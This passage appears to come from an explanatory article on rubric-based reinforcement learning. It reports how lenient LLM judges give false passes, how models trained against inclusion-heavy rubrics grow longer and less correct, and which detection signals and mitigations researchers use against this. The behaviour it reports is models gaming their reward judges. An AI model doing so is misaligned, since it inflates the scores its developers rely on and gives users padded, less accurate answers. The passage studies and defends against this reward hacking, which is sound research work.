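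The false passes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

A stronger judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it couldn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

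The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation for the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out, so a model can gain a lot by writing more. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rubrics with more negative criteria would prevent the decline.

Methods that train on failed criteria may be especially vulnerable to models gaming the judge. In RGR-GRPO, the model writes the refined answer to satisfy the criteria the judge marked as failed, and the same judge then decides its reward. Its benchmark gains can't come from gaming the judge alone, because those tests have known answers, but essays and medical consultations have no known answers to check against.

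Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The average is per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's scores was at least 0.91. The gap also peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

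Other researchers have tried to make gaming harder, or to make it easier to study. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves random criteria out of the reward at each step, so the model can't rely on the same ones every time. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, DR Tulu's developers kept adding negative criteria during training as the model found new ways to game the existing ones. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately gave a judge known biases, so they could identify when the model began to exploit them and test whether an automated agent could spot the same moment from the training logs.
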